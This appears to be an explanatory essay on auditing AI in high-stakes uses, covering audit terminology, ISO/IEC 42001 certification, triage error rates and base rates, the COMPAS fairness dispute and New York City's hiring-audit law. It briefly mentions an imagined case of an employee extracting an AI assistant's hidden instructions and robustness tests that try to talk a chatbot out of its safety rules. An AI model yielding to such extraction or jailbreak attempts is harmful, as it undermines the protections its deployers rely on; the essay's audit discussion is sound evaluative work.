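# Auditing AI in high-stakes uses: why requirements differ by use, and who can write them

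## What is an AI audit, and what can it certify?

An AI audit is a check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. An auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the criteria and reports a conclusion. Companies commission audits to reassure customers, some laws require them, and journalists and academics also conduct them on their own initiative. Most of the interest is in high-stakes uses, where an error can endanger people's safety or deprive them of their liberty, livelihood or access to essential services. Examples include ranking job applicants, reading medical scans, driving cars and choosing which benefit claimants to investigate.

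The word "audit" gets a good deal of authority from financial auditing, where its meaning is fairly settled, but it has no settled meaning in AI. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that people often use "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably.

Suppose a vendor tells a hospital that its triage software "passed an audit". The software takes a patient's description of their symptoms and recommends the emergency department, an appointment in the next day or two, or rest at home. The vendor might mean that doctors ran thousands of past cases through the version now on sale and counted the emergencies it missed, or that someone spent two days reading the company's policy documents. To find out, the hospital has to ask who the auditor was, what they examined, what criterion they applied, what evidence they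 used, and how much confidence the conclusion deserves.

The hospital's questions closely match a list that accountants already use. ICAEW, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, lists five elements of any assurance engagement: a three-party relationship (the practitioner, whoever is responsible for the matter under review, and the people who will rely on the result), an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient appropriate evidence and a written report. The one difference is that the hospital asks about the level of confidence separately, while ICAEW includes it in the report.

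### Five questions for the vendor

Vendors ship new versions of triage software, customers change its settings, and the same product may serve a children's ward and a rural phone line. The hospital therefore needs an audit of its own use case, meaning a particular system doing a particular task for particular people in a particular setting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how an audit's findings can be correct for the part of a system it covered but wrong for the whole, and calls this an abstraction error. The paper is about companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, but the same problems arise with triage software. Filters, thresholds and connected tools shape a system's behaviour, so changing one of them can put an audit out of date even if the underlying model stays the same. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe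 together. A triage model could assess every patient correctly and still fail the hospital if front-desk staff don't look at the screen where its recommendations appear.

The audit criterion is the requirement, including any threshold, against which the auditor judges the evidence. The choice of criterion can affect a score more than the choice of product. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared chatbots on respiratory cases. ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference level of urgency exactly in 77.3% of its responses, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70.7%. When the researchers also counted answers they had marked beforehand as acceptable, the figures rose to 88.7% and 82.0%. A vendor could truthfully quote its model's score on either criterion, and Gemini's score on the lenient one is higher than ChatGPT's on the strict one.

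Even a single kind of error can have several definitions. Under-triage means steering a patient towards less urgent care than they need. A systematic review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, reports rates from 2% to 17.2% across studies. The reviewers think the lowest figure may reflect a stricter definition that is tied to harm. Bogen recommends setting the acceptable range before running the test. Otherwise the vendor can choose the pass mark after seeing the score.

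*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* is a good example of audit evidence. It examined a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 short cases, and the researchers ran each one under 16 conditions, for 960 responses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. It handled stroke and anaphylaxis correctly, but directed patients with diabetic ketoacidosis or impending respiratory failure to an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. An auditor who had tested only textbook emergencies would have missed these errors. The evidence an auditor can collect also depends on access, which ranges from sending in questions and reading the answers to inspecting the model's internals.

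An audit also needs an auditor who is competent to do the work and has no stake in the result. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an anonymous whistleblower's accusation that Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, fabricated evidence for security certifications and sent customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. The allegations concern information security rather than AI, but if they are true, a customer holding such a certificate could hardly have spotted the problem by reading it.

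Published AI reports tend to give little information on this point. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on how fully they disclosed the context a reader would need. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were selected and paid. The scores measure only disclosure, so some of the testing behind those reports may have been excellent, but a reader has no way to know.

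How confident an auditor can be in a result depends partly on the number of cases tested. Suppose software must miss no more than 5% of emergencies. If it misses 3 of 100 past emergencies in one audit and 30 of 1,000 in another, both audits find a miss rate of 3%. But the 95% confidence interval, the usual statistical margin around such a figure, runs from about 1% to 8.5% in the small test and from about 2% to 4.3% in the large one, so only the large test gives good grounds for believing that the software meets the limit. Findings of no significant difference need the same caution. The ChatGPT Health researchers found no significant effect of a patient's race or sex, but added that their confidence intervals did not exclude differences large enough to matter clinically.

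What an audit can certify also depends on how much the auditor took on trust. Financial auditors give "limited" assurance when they find nothing wrong in a fairly light review, and "reasonable" assurance when they have done enough work to state that the claim holds. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for developers of advanced AI. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks with one system, relies heavily on the company's own statements, and can say only that no evidence of a given danger turned up in that time. At the second, the auditor spends months, reruns a sample of the company's internal tests, and checks that staff followed the release procedure. The third takes years of continuous access. The fourth is meant to be reliable even if the company is trying to cheat. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible and very roughly estimated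 the cost of the lowest at $300,000 to $600,000.

### Audits and their neighbours

An evaluation may only measure something. The ChatGPT Health test measures the rate of missed emergencies, but somebody still has to decide what rate is acceptable in a hospital, though 52% is presumably too high. An audit uses measurements like this as evidence for a verdict on whether a system meets a criterion. Bogen reports that under the EU's Digital Services Act, auditors of the largest online platforms must give one of three verdicts: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

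An impact assessment examines who an AI system could hurt, and how. ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary technical standard from the International Organization for Standardization and its electrical counterpart, the IEC (ISO, 2023), defines it as a documented process in which an organisation identifies, evaluates and addresses the effects of its AI on individuals, groups and societies. The organisation does the assessment itself, and the result need not be a pass or a fail.

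Certification comes after a successful audit. According to DQS, a company that sells certification, an accredited body usually audits a client against ISO/IEC 42001 in two stages, issues a certificate if the client conforms, and carries out periodic surveillance to keep the certificate valid. Assurance is the broadest term and means justified confidence in a claim about a system, whether that confidence comes from audits, tests, certification or monitoring. But usage varies. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for somewhat punitive checks on outcomes, mostly after deployment, and "assurance" for constructive work on both process and outcomes throughout a system's life. Other researchers call all of this work auditing.

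Who starts the audit also matters. In an internal audit, the developer checks itself. ISO counts an audit as internal even when an outside firm conducts it on the organisation's behalf. Internal auditors can see a great deal, but Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, note that their findings rarely reach outsiders. In a contracted external audit, an independent firm examines the system by agreement, usually within a scope the client has accepted. Adversarial auditors work without an agreement, so they choose their own questions and publish what they like, but they can use only what they can get from outside.

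AI auditing has a short history. Its best-known adversarial audit dates from 2016, when ProPublica, an American newsroom, analysed COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and reported bias against Black defendants. Auditing itself is much older, and scholars had already raised doubts about it. Verma and colleagues quote Michael Power, an accounting researcher, who described audit in 1996 as "an active process of making things auditable", meaning that organisations reshape themselves to produce whatever auditors can check. Formal standards for AI came later, with ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 and ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for those who certify against it, in July 2025.

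### Auditing the company or auditing the system

Both standards concern the management of AI. An auditor working from ISO/IEC 42001 examines an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation runs its AI work. An auditor of the triage software itself would run cases through it and examine the outputs. Kim and colleagues, following earlier work by Jakob Mökander, call the two approaches process audits and technology-oriented audits, and observe that researchers who work on one seldom talk to those who work on the other.

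Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation defines the scope of its own management system. Top management adopts an AI policy, and the organisation sets criteria for which risks are acceptable, assesses its risks against them and chooses controls. It records the controls in a "statement of applicability", justifying each one it includes or leaves out. It then monitors results, audits itself and corrects what goes wrong. European standards bodies adopted the text unchanged in March 2026. However, the standard does not test individual products, which are what the EU's AI Act regulates, as AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* notes.

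The companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, aims to ensure that certifiers are competent. ISO (2025) requires each auditor to have at least four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year with AI systems, and 24 hours of audit training. The team must collectively understand the client's industry and its technology. A certifier may not also sell the client advice on managing AI or conduct its internal audits, whatever those services are called. If the client withholds confidential material that the certifier needs for a proper audit, the audit cannot go ahead. These rules are sensible but limited in scope. Esther Mallowah, head of tech policy at ICAEW, the accountants' institute, warns in its *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) that ISO/IEC 42006 covers one specific kind of audit and is not a standard for AI auditing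 in general, as people sometimes assume.

The triage vendor could earn certification even if its software misses one emergency in ten, leaving those patients to go home or wait for an appointment. It would draw the scope around its clinical products and decide that this miss rate is tolerable because the software only advises and a nurse makes the final decision. It would write an impact assessment, choose its controls, explain any it left out, log complaints and review them every quarter. If the auditors found the paperwork complete and the staff following it, they would issue the certificate. They could object if the tolerance broke a law or contradicted the vendor's own policy, but ISO sets no maximum error rate for them to apply.

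ISO seems to have anticipated the misreading, since every certificate must carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A vendor who advertises "ISO-certified triage software" is therefore claiming something the certifier did not grant. Security auditors worry that their own certificates will be misread in the same way. In *Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable*, Singh (2026) imagines an AI assistant whose vendor holds all the necessary certifications. A few weeks later, an employee extracts the assistant's hidden instructions in casual conversation.

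Process audits are still useful. A test describes only the version tested, and the vendor may release another next month. Routinely checking updates gives some protection against this, and a process audit can show whether the vendor does so. ISO also expects the audit team to be able to trace signs of serious incidents to the part of the management system that failed to prevent them. But process audits can certify good software only if good management reliably produces it. Kim and colleagues call this a widely accepted premise and say that proving it would take long-term studies across many fields. They therefore examine both process and outcomes, and the hospital should too. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is decent evidence about how the vendor works, but someone still has to count the emergencies the software misses.

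### Counting the mistakes

The counts below are invented. The software has assessed 1,000 patients, and doctors have since established which of them were emergencies.

| | Emergency | Not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags an emergency | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Software does not flag | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that the software flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false negative rate is the share it misses, 10%. Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that it correctly does not flag, 720 of 900, or 80%, and the false positive rate is the share it wrongly flags, 20%. Each pair adds up to 100%. Lowering the score at which the software raises a flag generally catches more emergencies but also causes more false alarms, so a vendor who quotes sensitivity without specificity has left out how often the software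 wrongly flags non-emergencies.

A nurse looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, which here is 90 of 270 flags, or 33%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who are not emergencies, 720 of 730, or 98.6%. That figure can sound safer than it is, because the other 1.4% are the ten emergencies the software missed.

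Overall accuracy, the number most likely to appear in marketing material, is 81%. A program that never flagged anyone would miss every emergency but still be 90% accurate on the same patients.

Accuracy and the predictive values depend on the base rate, meaning how common the condition is among the people the system assesses. For the positive predictive value the relation is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

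Test sets often have a base rate unlike that of any real waiting room. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports an overall accuracy of 89.11% on 50 written cases, half of which needed the emergency department at once, and the researchers advise interpreting the figure in light of that mix. If half the patients were emergencies, the invented software above would have a positive predictive value of 82%. On a telephone line where one caller in a hundred is an emergency, that value would drop to about 4%, assuming that sensitivity and specificity stayed the same for the new callers, which somebody would have to check. Nurses on that line would get 22 false alarms for every correct one.

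## Why can one set of requirements not serve every use?

If a regulator required at least half of all flags to be right, the hypothetical triage software would pass where half the patients are emergencies and fail on the telephone line, even with identical code. Writing the requirement in terms of sensitivity and specificity would mostly hide this problem, although neither measure depends directly on the base rate.

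Suppose the rule is 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, for every test in every industry. A test that exactly meets it assesses 10,000 people.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 4,500 | 90 |
| Missed cases | 500 | 10 |
| False alarms | 500 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | about 8% |

The test satisfies the rule and has an overall accuracy of 90% in both populations. But at a 1% base rate only one flag in twelve is correct, because the test flags 990 of 9,900 healthy people and 90 of 100 ill ones. For half the flags to be correct at that base rate, the test would need a specificity of about 99.1%. The requirement therefore has to account for how common the condition is, and the auditor has to find that out where the buyer will use the software rather than copy it from the vendor's test set.

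If only one in twelve of the people a system flags is flagged correctly, whether it should fail the audit depends on what happens to the other eleven. Finding 90 ill people may justify 990 false alarms when a flag leads to a second blood test, but the same proportion of false alarms probably isn't acceptable when a flag stops somebody's benefit payments.

### Harm and the cost of each error

Under EU law, how strictly a use of AI is regulated depends partly on how easily its harms can be put right. *Article 7* of the EU's AI Act, published online by AI Act Documents, allows the European Commission to add new uses to the Act's list of high-risk ones. The factors the Commission must consider, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome, how large the benefits are, and whether existing law already offers redress. Harm to health, safety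 or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

Whether an error can be reversed mainly affects when an auditor needs evidence. An online shop that recommends the wrong shoes can learn from complaints, so monitoring and a refund policy might be enough evidence. Complaints about triage software come too late for the patient, so the auditor should want test results from before release. Many cases fall in between. A benefits office can pay arrears to a claimant it wrongly refused, but that does not undo an eviction, so an audit there should look at how long appeals take as well as how often the software is wrong.

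The two kinds of error also rarely cost the same. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates for tools that predict reoffending, in which a false negative costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false positive. This ratio determines where the threshold should go. If the scores are accurate probabilities, flagging a defendant minimises the expected cost whenever:

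probability of reoffending > 1 ÷ (1 + cost of a false negative ÷ cost of a false positive)

A ratio of 2.6 gives a threshold of 28%, and a ratio of 15 gives one of about 6%. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. He was writing about convictions, but applied to bail, his ratio would raise the threshold to 91%. An auditor can check whether a court's threshold matches the ratio the court says it uses, but can't determine by testing which ratio is right.

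The same wrong prediction can do more or less harm depending on how it is used. US federal probation services use a tool called the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which also predicts reoffending. Chouldechova cites it as a tool meant to reduce risk, where a high score brings something that could be viewed as a benefit. She restricts her own analysis to uses where a high score brings a stricter penalty. I expect some people on probation would disagree about the benefit, since officers also use the tool to decide how closely to supervise them. Auditors of such a tool need to establish what a high score leads to before they can judge which error is worse.

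### Truth, change, human review and the law

To count a system's errors, an auditor needs to know the true answers. A biopsy can usually settle within weeks whether a shadow on a scan was a tumour. Checking a prediction of reoffending takes two years under the definition used by the maker of COMPAS, a tool that makes such predictions. An employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a court never finds out what a detained defendant would have done if free. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) notes that true answers may arrive late or not at all, and proposes that auditors estimate the risk that a system is breaking a requirement and state how uncertain the estimate is. A rule that every audit must report both false positive and false negative rates is therefore sensible for software that reads scans but partly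 impossible for hiring software. The auditor can count the hires who did badly but not the rejected applicants who would have done well, so the audit needs other evidence, such as whether the skills the software scores matter in the job.

How long an audit result stays valid depends on how stable the setting is. Vadlamani and colleagues describe shifts in the incoming data, users who change their behaviour in response to the system, and uses that nobody planned, and one of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016. Broken bones look much the same from year to year, although hospitals do buy new scanners. Fraudsters study the systems that catch them and adapt. Annual re-auditing might therefore be excessive for software that finds fractures and much too infrequent for software that finds fraud, so a re-audit requirement has to specify what kind of change should trigger a new audit.

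How much human review helps depends on what the reviewer sees. Vendors often answer worries about errors by saying that a person makes the final decision, and that is frequently true. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, observe that in courts and in medicine the score usually goes to a human expert as one input. In the earlier example of 10,000 people at a 1% base rate, a doctor who reviewed all 1,080 flags without a mistake would remove the 990 false alarms but find none of the ten missed cases, because they were not flagged. A real doctor who has just dismissed eleven false alarms may well dismiss the twelfth flag too, even if it is correct.

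If a vendor relies on human review as a safeguard, the audit should test the reviewer and the software together. But Vadlamani and colleagues say that no good benchmarks exist for auditing how people work with AI and that it is unclear where to start. Until that changes, auditors should probably hesitate to accept a higher error rate just because a human is involved.

Legal duties also vary within a single statute. The European Parliament's timetable guide, *AI Act* (2025), explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Duties for listed high-risk uses such as hiring begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. Under the July 2026 amendments, which appear in AI Act Documents' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few of the Act's articles apply to a group of products that includes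 motor vehicles. Carmakers must mainly follow vehicle-safety law instead. An auditor who applied the hiring rules to a car would check requirements that don't apply to the carmaker and probably miss several that do.

### COMPAS and the meaning of "fair"

Even a common rule that software must treat groups equally might not settle much about discrimination. The best-known reason for doubt is the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending.

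Broward County in Florida used COMPAS mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. The software gave each defendant a score from 1 to 10. The analysis in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending, and compared the predictions with new arrests over two years for 7,214 defendants. These are its results for Black and white defendants:

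| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, rejected this conclusion "unequivocally" in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a high score meant about the same thing whoever received it, and the last row of the table broadly supports that.

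ProPublica and Northpointe used different audit criteria. ProPublica used error rate balance, which requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. Northpointe used predictive parity, which requires flags to be right equally often in each group. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes these criteria as expressing different theories of fairness between groups. Vadlamani and colleagues report that an auditing tool, AVOIR, validated each side's claims under that side's own definition. Even an auditor with perfect access to the software could not have settled the dispute without first choosing a definition.

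COMPAS still lacks error rate balance at the higher cut-off that critics proposed, which counts only scores of 8 or more as high risk. Chouldechova found a significant imbalance at that cut-off, and when ProPublica tried it, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to receive a false high-risk rating.

### Why a better tool could not satisfy everyone

One might hope that Northpointe could have fixed its software to meet both criteria. Chouldechova showed that it could not, using an identity that connects the four numbers in the table:

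FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The identity follows from the definitions of these quantities, so it holds however the software works.

Suppose that in two groups of 1,000 defendants, 60% of the software's flags are right and it misses 35% of reoffenders. In group A, half the people reoffend. The software correctly flags 325 of those 500. These are 60% of its flags, so about 217 other flags are wrong. The wrong flags all fall on the 500 people who do not reoffend, which makes the false positive rate 43%. In group B, 30% of people reoffend. The software correctly flags 195 of those 300, which implies 130 wrong flags among the other 700 people and a false positive rate of 19%.

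Northpointe could equalise the false positive rates in this example, but only by giving something else up. If it raised group B's rate to 43% and still missed 35% of reoffenders, about 303 people in group B would be wrongly flagged. Only 39% of the group's flags would be correct, compared with 60% in group A, so a judge would have good reason to take a flag less seriously for a defendant from group B.

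The conflict disappears when the groups have equal base rates. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) mentions one other case where it disappears, when a tool never produces a false positive, but courts are unlikely to be offered such a tool.

Kleinberg and colleagues independently proved a more general result about scores, rather than yes-or-no flags. They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that about 70% of the people with a 70% score turn out positive. People who turn out positive should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who turn out negative. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof covers any way of assigning scores, so a court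 that replaced COMPAS with human judgement would face the same choice.

These results show that some gap must exist, but its size depends on how well the tool predicts, so they don't excuse every gap. If 90% of flags were right in both groups, and the software still missed 35% of reoffenders, the false positive rates in the example would drop from 43% and 19% to about 7% and 3%. Only 61% of COMPAS's flags were right, which left plenty of room for improvement, although reoffending may be hard to predict.

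### Choosing a fairness criterion

*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* suggests that predictive parity tends to matter more to the person making decisions, and error rate balance more to the people those decisions affect. This seems right for bail, where a judge wants "high risk" to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who would not reoffend wants to know how likely the software is to label them high risk anyway.

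Chouldechova quantifies the defendant's side with a hypothetical policy that gives everyone with a high score the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups equals the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties, multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high score added 12 months, then at the rates in the COMPAS table, Black defendants who did not reoffend would receive about 2.6 months more, on average, than white defendants who did not reoffend. No court applies a rule this crude, but the calculation shows how a difference in false positive rates can lead to a difference in jail time.

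The conflict matters less where one of the errors does little harm. A telephone triage service could aim for equal false negative rates and equal predictive values, and let the false positive rates differ. Callers in one group would then make more unnecessary trips to hospital, which is unfair but much better than missing more of their heart attacks. Hiring may call for a different criterion, such as statistical parity, which means equal selection rates across groups. Chouldechova considers it well suited to employment but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Audits of hiring software commonly compare selection rates using an impact ratio.

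Someone has to choose which groups to compare as well as which fairness criterion to apply. COMPAS roughly satisfied predictive parity by race, but ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men rated high-risk. By predictive parity, the standard Northpointe preferred, the score overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County wasn't using it. An audit of the county's use should have caught this, even if an audit of the product missed it.

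The criteria also differ in which data problems can distort them. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept 998 reoffenders whose scores were too recent for a full two years of follow-up, while dropping people with equally recent scores who had not reoffended. Correcting this lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the predictive values substantially. The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rates barely move. ProPublica's main finding therefore held despite a fairly serious mistake, but an auditor relying on predictive values from the same file would have had to redo the analysis. The base rates of 51% and 39% come from the uncorrected data and are presumably also too high.

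A deeper problem is that arrests are an imperfect record of offences. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels (2020)* describes a popular reading of the impossibility results, in which unequal error rates are a perhaps unimportant by-product of unequal re-arrest rates. That reading depends on accurate arrest data. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, some white defendants who were rated low-risk and reoffended are not counted as false negatives, and part of the difference in re-arrest rates reflects policing. No statistical criterion computed from arrests alone can detect this. An audit requirement for such a tool should therefore cover what the outcome data measure as well as how well the software predicts them.

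### The case for common requirements

Industries still have reasons to share some rules instead of each writing its own from scratch. A hospital comparing two triage products needs results on the same measure, which it cannot get if each vendor can plausibly claim that its situation calls for a different one. Common terms and report formats would also help regulators spot a weak audit without learning a new vocabulary for each sector.

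Cost is another argument for using one set of requirements. A 2026 Council of the EU document says that delays to technical standards and to national arrangements for assessing products made complying with the AI Act more burdensome than expected. This is decent evidence that the lack of shared specifications, including the European harmonised standards meant to supply them, raises firms' costs. It is weaker evidence that identical requirements for every use would be cheap, because firms would also have to pay for irrelevant tests.

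The argument I find most persuasive for a common minimum standard is that it gives vendors less reason to relabel their products. If triage software faces strict rules and health information does not, a vendor has an obvious reason to call its triage software health information. The official text of the AI Act on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, describes its rules as "horizontal", meaning that they apply across sectors, to ensure consistent protection. It also warns against divergent enforcement, but accepts that a sector's own law may protect people equally well or better.

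Giving everyone the same fixed test stops a company from choosing an easy one, but it also creates a loophole, because the company knows exactly what to prepare for. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars performed well in a standard test and badly on the road. The test was worth cheating because everyone faced it.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to separate needs shared across uses from those specific to particular uses. It covers only robustness, meaning whether a system keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. The researchers screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and derived 43 requirements, which 128 practitioners then rated. Two respondents pointed out that auditors often cannot inspect models and services supplied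 by other companies, so the researchers added a 44th requirement, which nobody has rated.

"Meta-requirements" state what an audit must address and leave the method open. Under one, auditors must define which disturbances they will test, which might be blur and fog for an image classifier or attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules. Under another, the audit must state when a person must review a result and whether that person can overrule or stop the system.

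Practitioners agreed with the requirements in 81% of ratings. They wanted both consistency and flexibility. 83% agreed that audits should use standardised metrics, and 86% agreed that audits should adapt to the field in which the system operates. Standardised metrics also drew the most disagreement of any requirement, at 11%. In several comments, practitioners accepted common measures and reporting but objected to using identical tools and methods everywhere.

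I would not put much weight on the percentages. About 57% of the respondents were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness. Few people are likely to oppose a requirement to check data quality, and Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that propositions this easy to agree with may attract favourable answers. More importantly, nobody has yet tried the requirements in real audits, so there is no evidence that they help auditors find more faults or agree with each other more often. The researchers suggest giving several auditors the same system and comparing their conclusions, which would be a much better test than another survey.

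### What to share and what to set for each use

For standards bodies, Owotogbe and colleagues recommend sharing terminology, the way auditors define claims, minimum evidence, disclosure of access, auditor competence, reporting, reassessment and the follow-up of findings. Methods and thresholds should vary with the field, the type of system, the risk and the setting. The analysis of error costs and fairness above points to much the same division, and suggests adding the fairness criterion and the source of the true answer to the local list. A common framework can require every audit to answer certain questions. It can't supply the answers, as an illustrative comparison of two uses makes clear:

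| Every audit states | Telephone triage | Risk score for bail |
|---|---|---|
| The more serious error | Telling an emergency patient to wait | Disputed, so the court must state and defend its view |
| Where the true answer comes from | Later diagnosis, including for callers told to stay at home | New arrests within two years, among released defendants only |
| The base rate in this setting | Perhaps 1% of callers | 36% in the corrected Broward County data |
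| The fairness criterion | Equal rates of missed emergencies | Predictive parity or error rate balance, with reasons |
| What triggers a new audit | A new software version or a new group of callers | New bail rules or a change in policing |

A vendor could still exploit the loophole by filling in the local answers to suit itself. Owotogbe and colleagues propose that standards require a justification for each choice and each deviation. That would help, provided that the vendor has to commit to its answers before the test and someone else can reject them. Someone also has to set the maximum error rate, which ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to the vendor, and the right maximum for telephone triage will not be right for a different use.

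## What must an audit show when software ranks job applicants or flags benefit claimants?

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to use hiring software only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit results. The law sets no limit on how unequal the software's outcomes may be. It applies where the software's score, ranking or recommendation is the only thing the employer considers, counts for more than any other factor, or is used to overrule a human conclusion.

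### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The audit is mostly arithmetic. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor works out each group's selection rate, meaning the share of its applicants who move forward, and divides it by the rate of the most selected group. The result is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates it for men and women, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. With invented numbers for the two sexes, it looks like this:

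| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 1.00 |
| Women | 800 | 120 | 15% | 0.75 |

The calculation matches one in the 1978 federal guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces US law against job discrimination. According to EEOC (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". At 0.75, the women in the example fall below that threshold, and the employer would have had to select eight more of them to reach it.

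The guidelines treat four-fifths as a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. In the example, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if men and women had equal prospects. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.61 to 0.92, so an auditor can be confident that the software selects women less often, but much less confident that the underlying ratio is below 0.8.

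The federal guidelines have a second step, which New York left out. An employer whose test has an adverse impact must show that the test is valid, for instance with data showing that scores correlate with important elements of job performance. The employer must also look for equally valid methods with less adverse impact. Under Local Law 144, the employer publishes its ratio and can keep using the software whatever the ratio is, although other discrimination law still applies.

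The four-fifths rule may not survive much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which wrote the opinion, also rejects the guidelines' reading of Title VII, the main US statute on job discrimination. It argues that employers need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable or useful, or that it serves a valid business purpose, which is much easier than proving that scores predict performance. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a plan to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review, and the law firm Ogletree gives January 2027 as the projected effective date. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers could still be liable for practices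 that unintentionally disadvantage a group.

New York City's rule takes its race and sex categories from a report that employers file with the EEOC. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the report, and in December it voted 2–1 to end the data collection, according to Hsu (2026) in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex*. The city may now need to write the categories into its own rule.

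### Small groups and pooled data

The ratio is unstable for small groups. Suppose 20% of applicants in the largest racial group move forward, and a smaller group has only 20 applicants.

| Selected out of 20 | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.00 |

If a fifth member of the small group moved forward, that group would have the highest selection rate, and the larger group's rate would be 80% of it. If the software gave every applicant the same 20% chance, three or fewer members of the small group would move forward about 41% of the time, so fair software would often seem to break the four-fifths rule. Software that gave the small group half everyone else's chance would still satisfy the rule about 13% of the time.

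The city's worked example has the same problem. Seven of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women move forward, which gives a ratio of 0.789. If one more had moved forward, the ratio would have been about 0.90.

To deal with this, the rule lets auditors leave a group out of the ratio if it makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they explain why and publish the group's size and selection rate. But a ratio's reliability depends on the number of people in the group rather than its share of the data. Among 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a stable ratio. In another of the city's examples, the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men make up 2.4% of only 168 applicants, so the auditor cannot leave them out.

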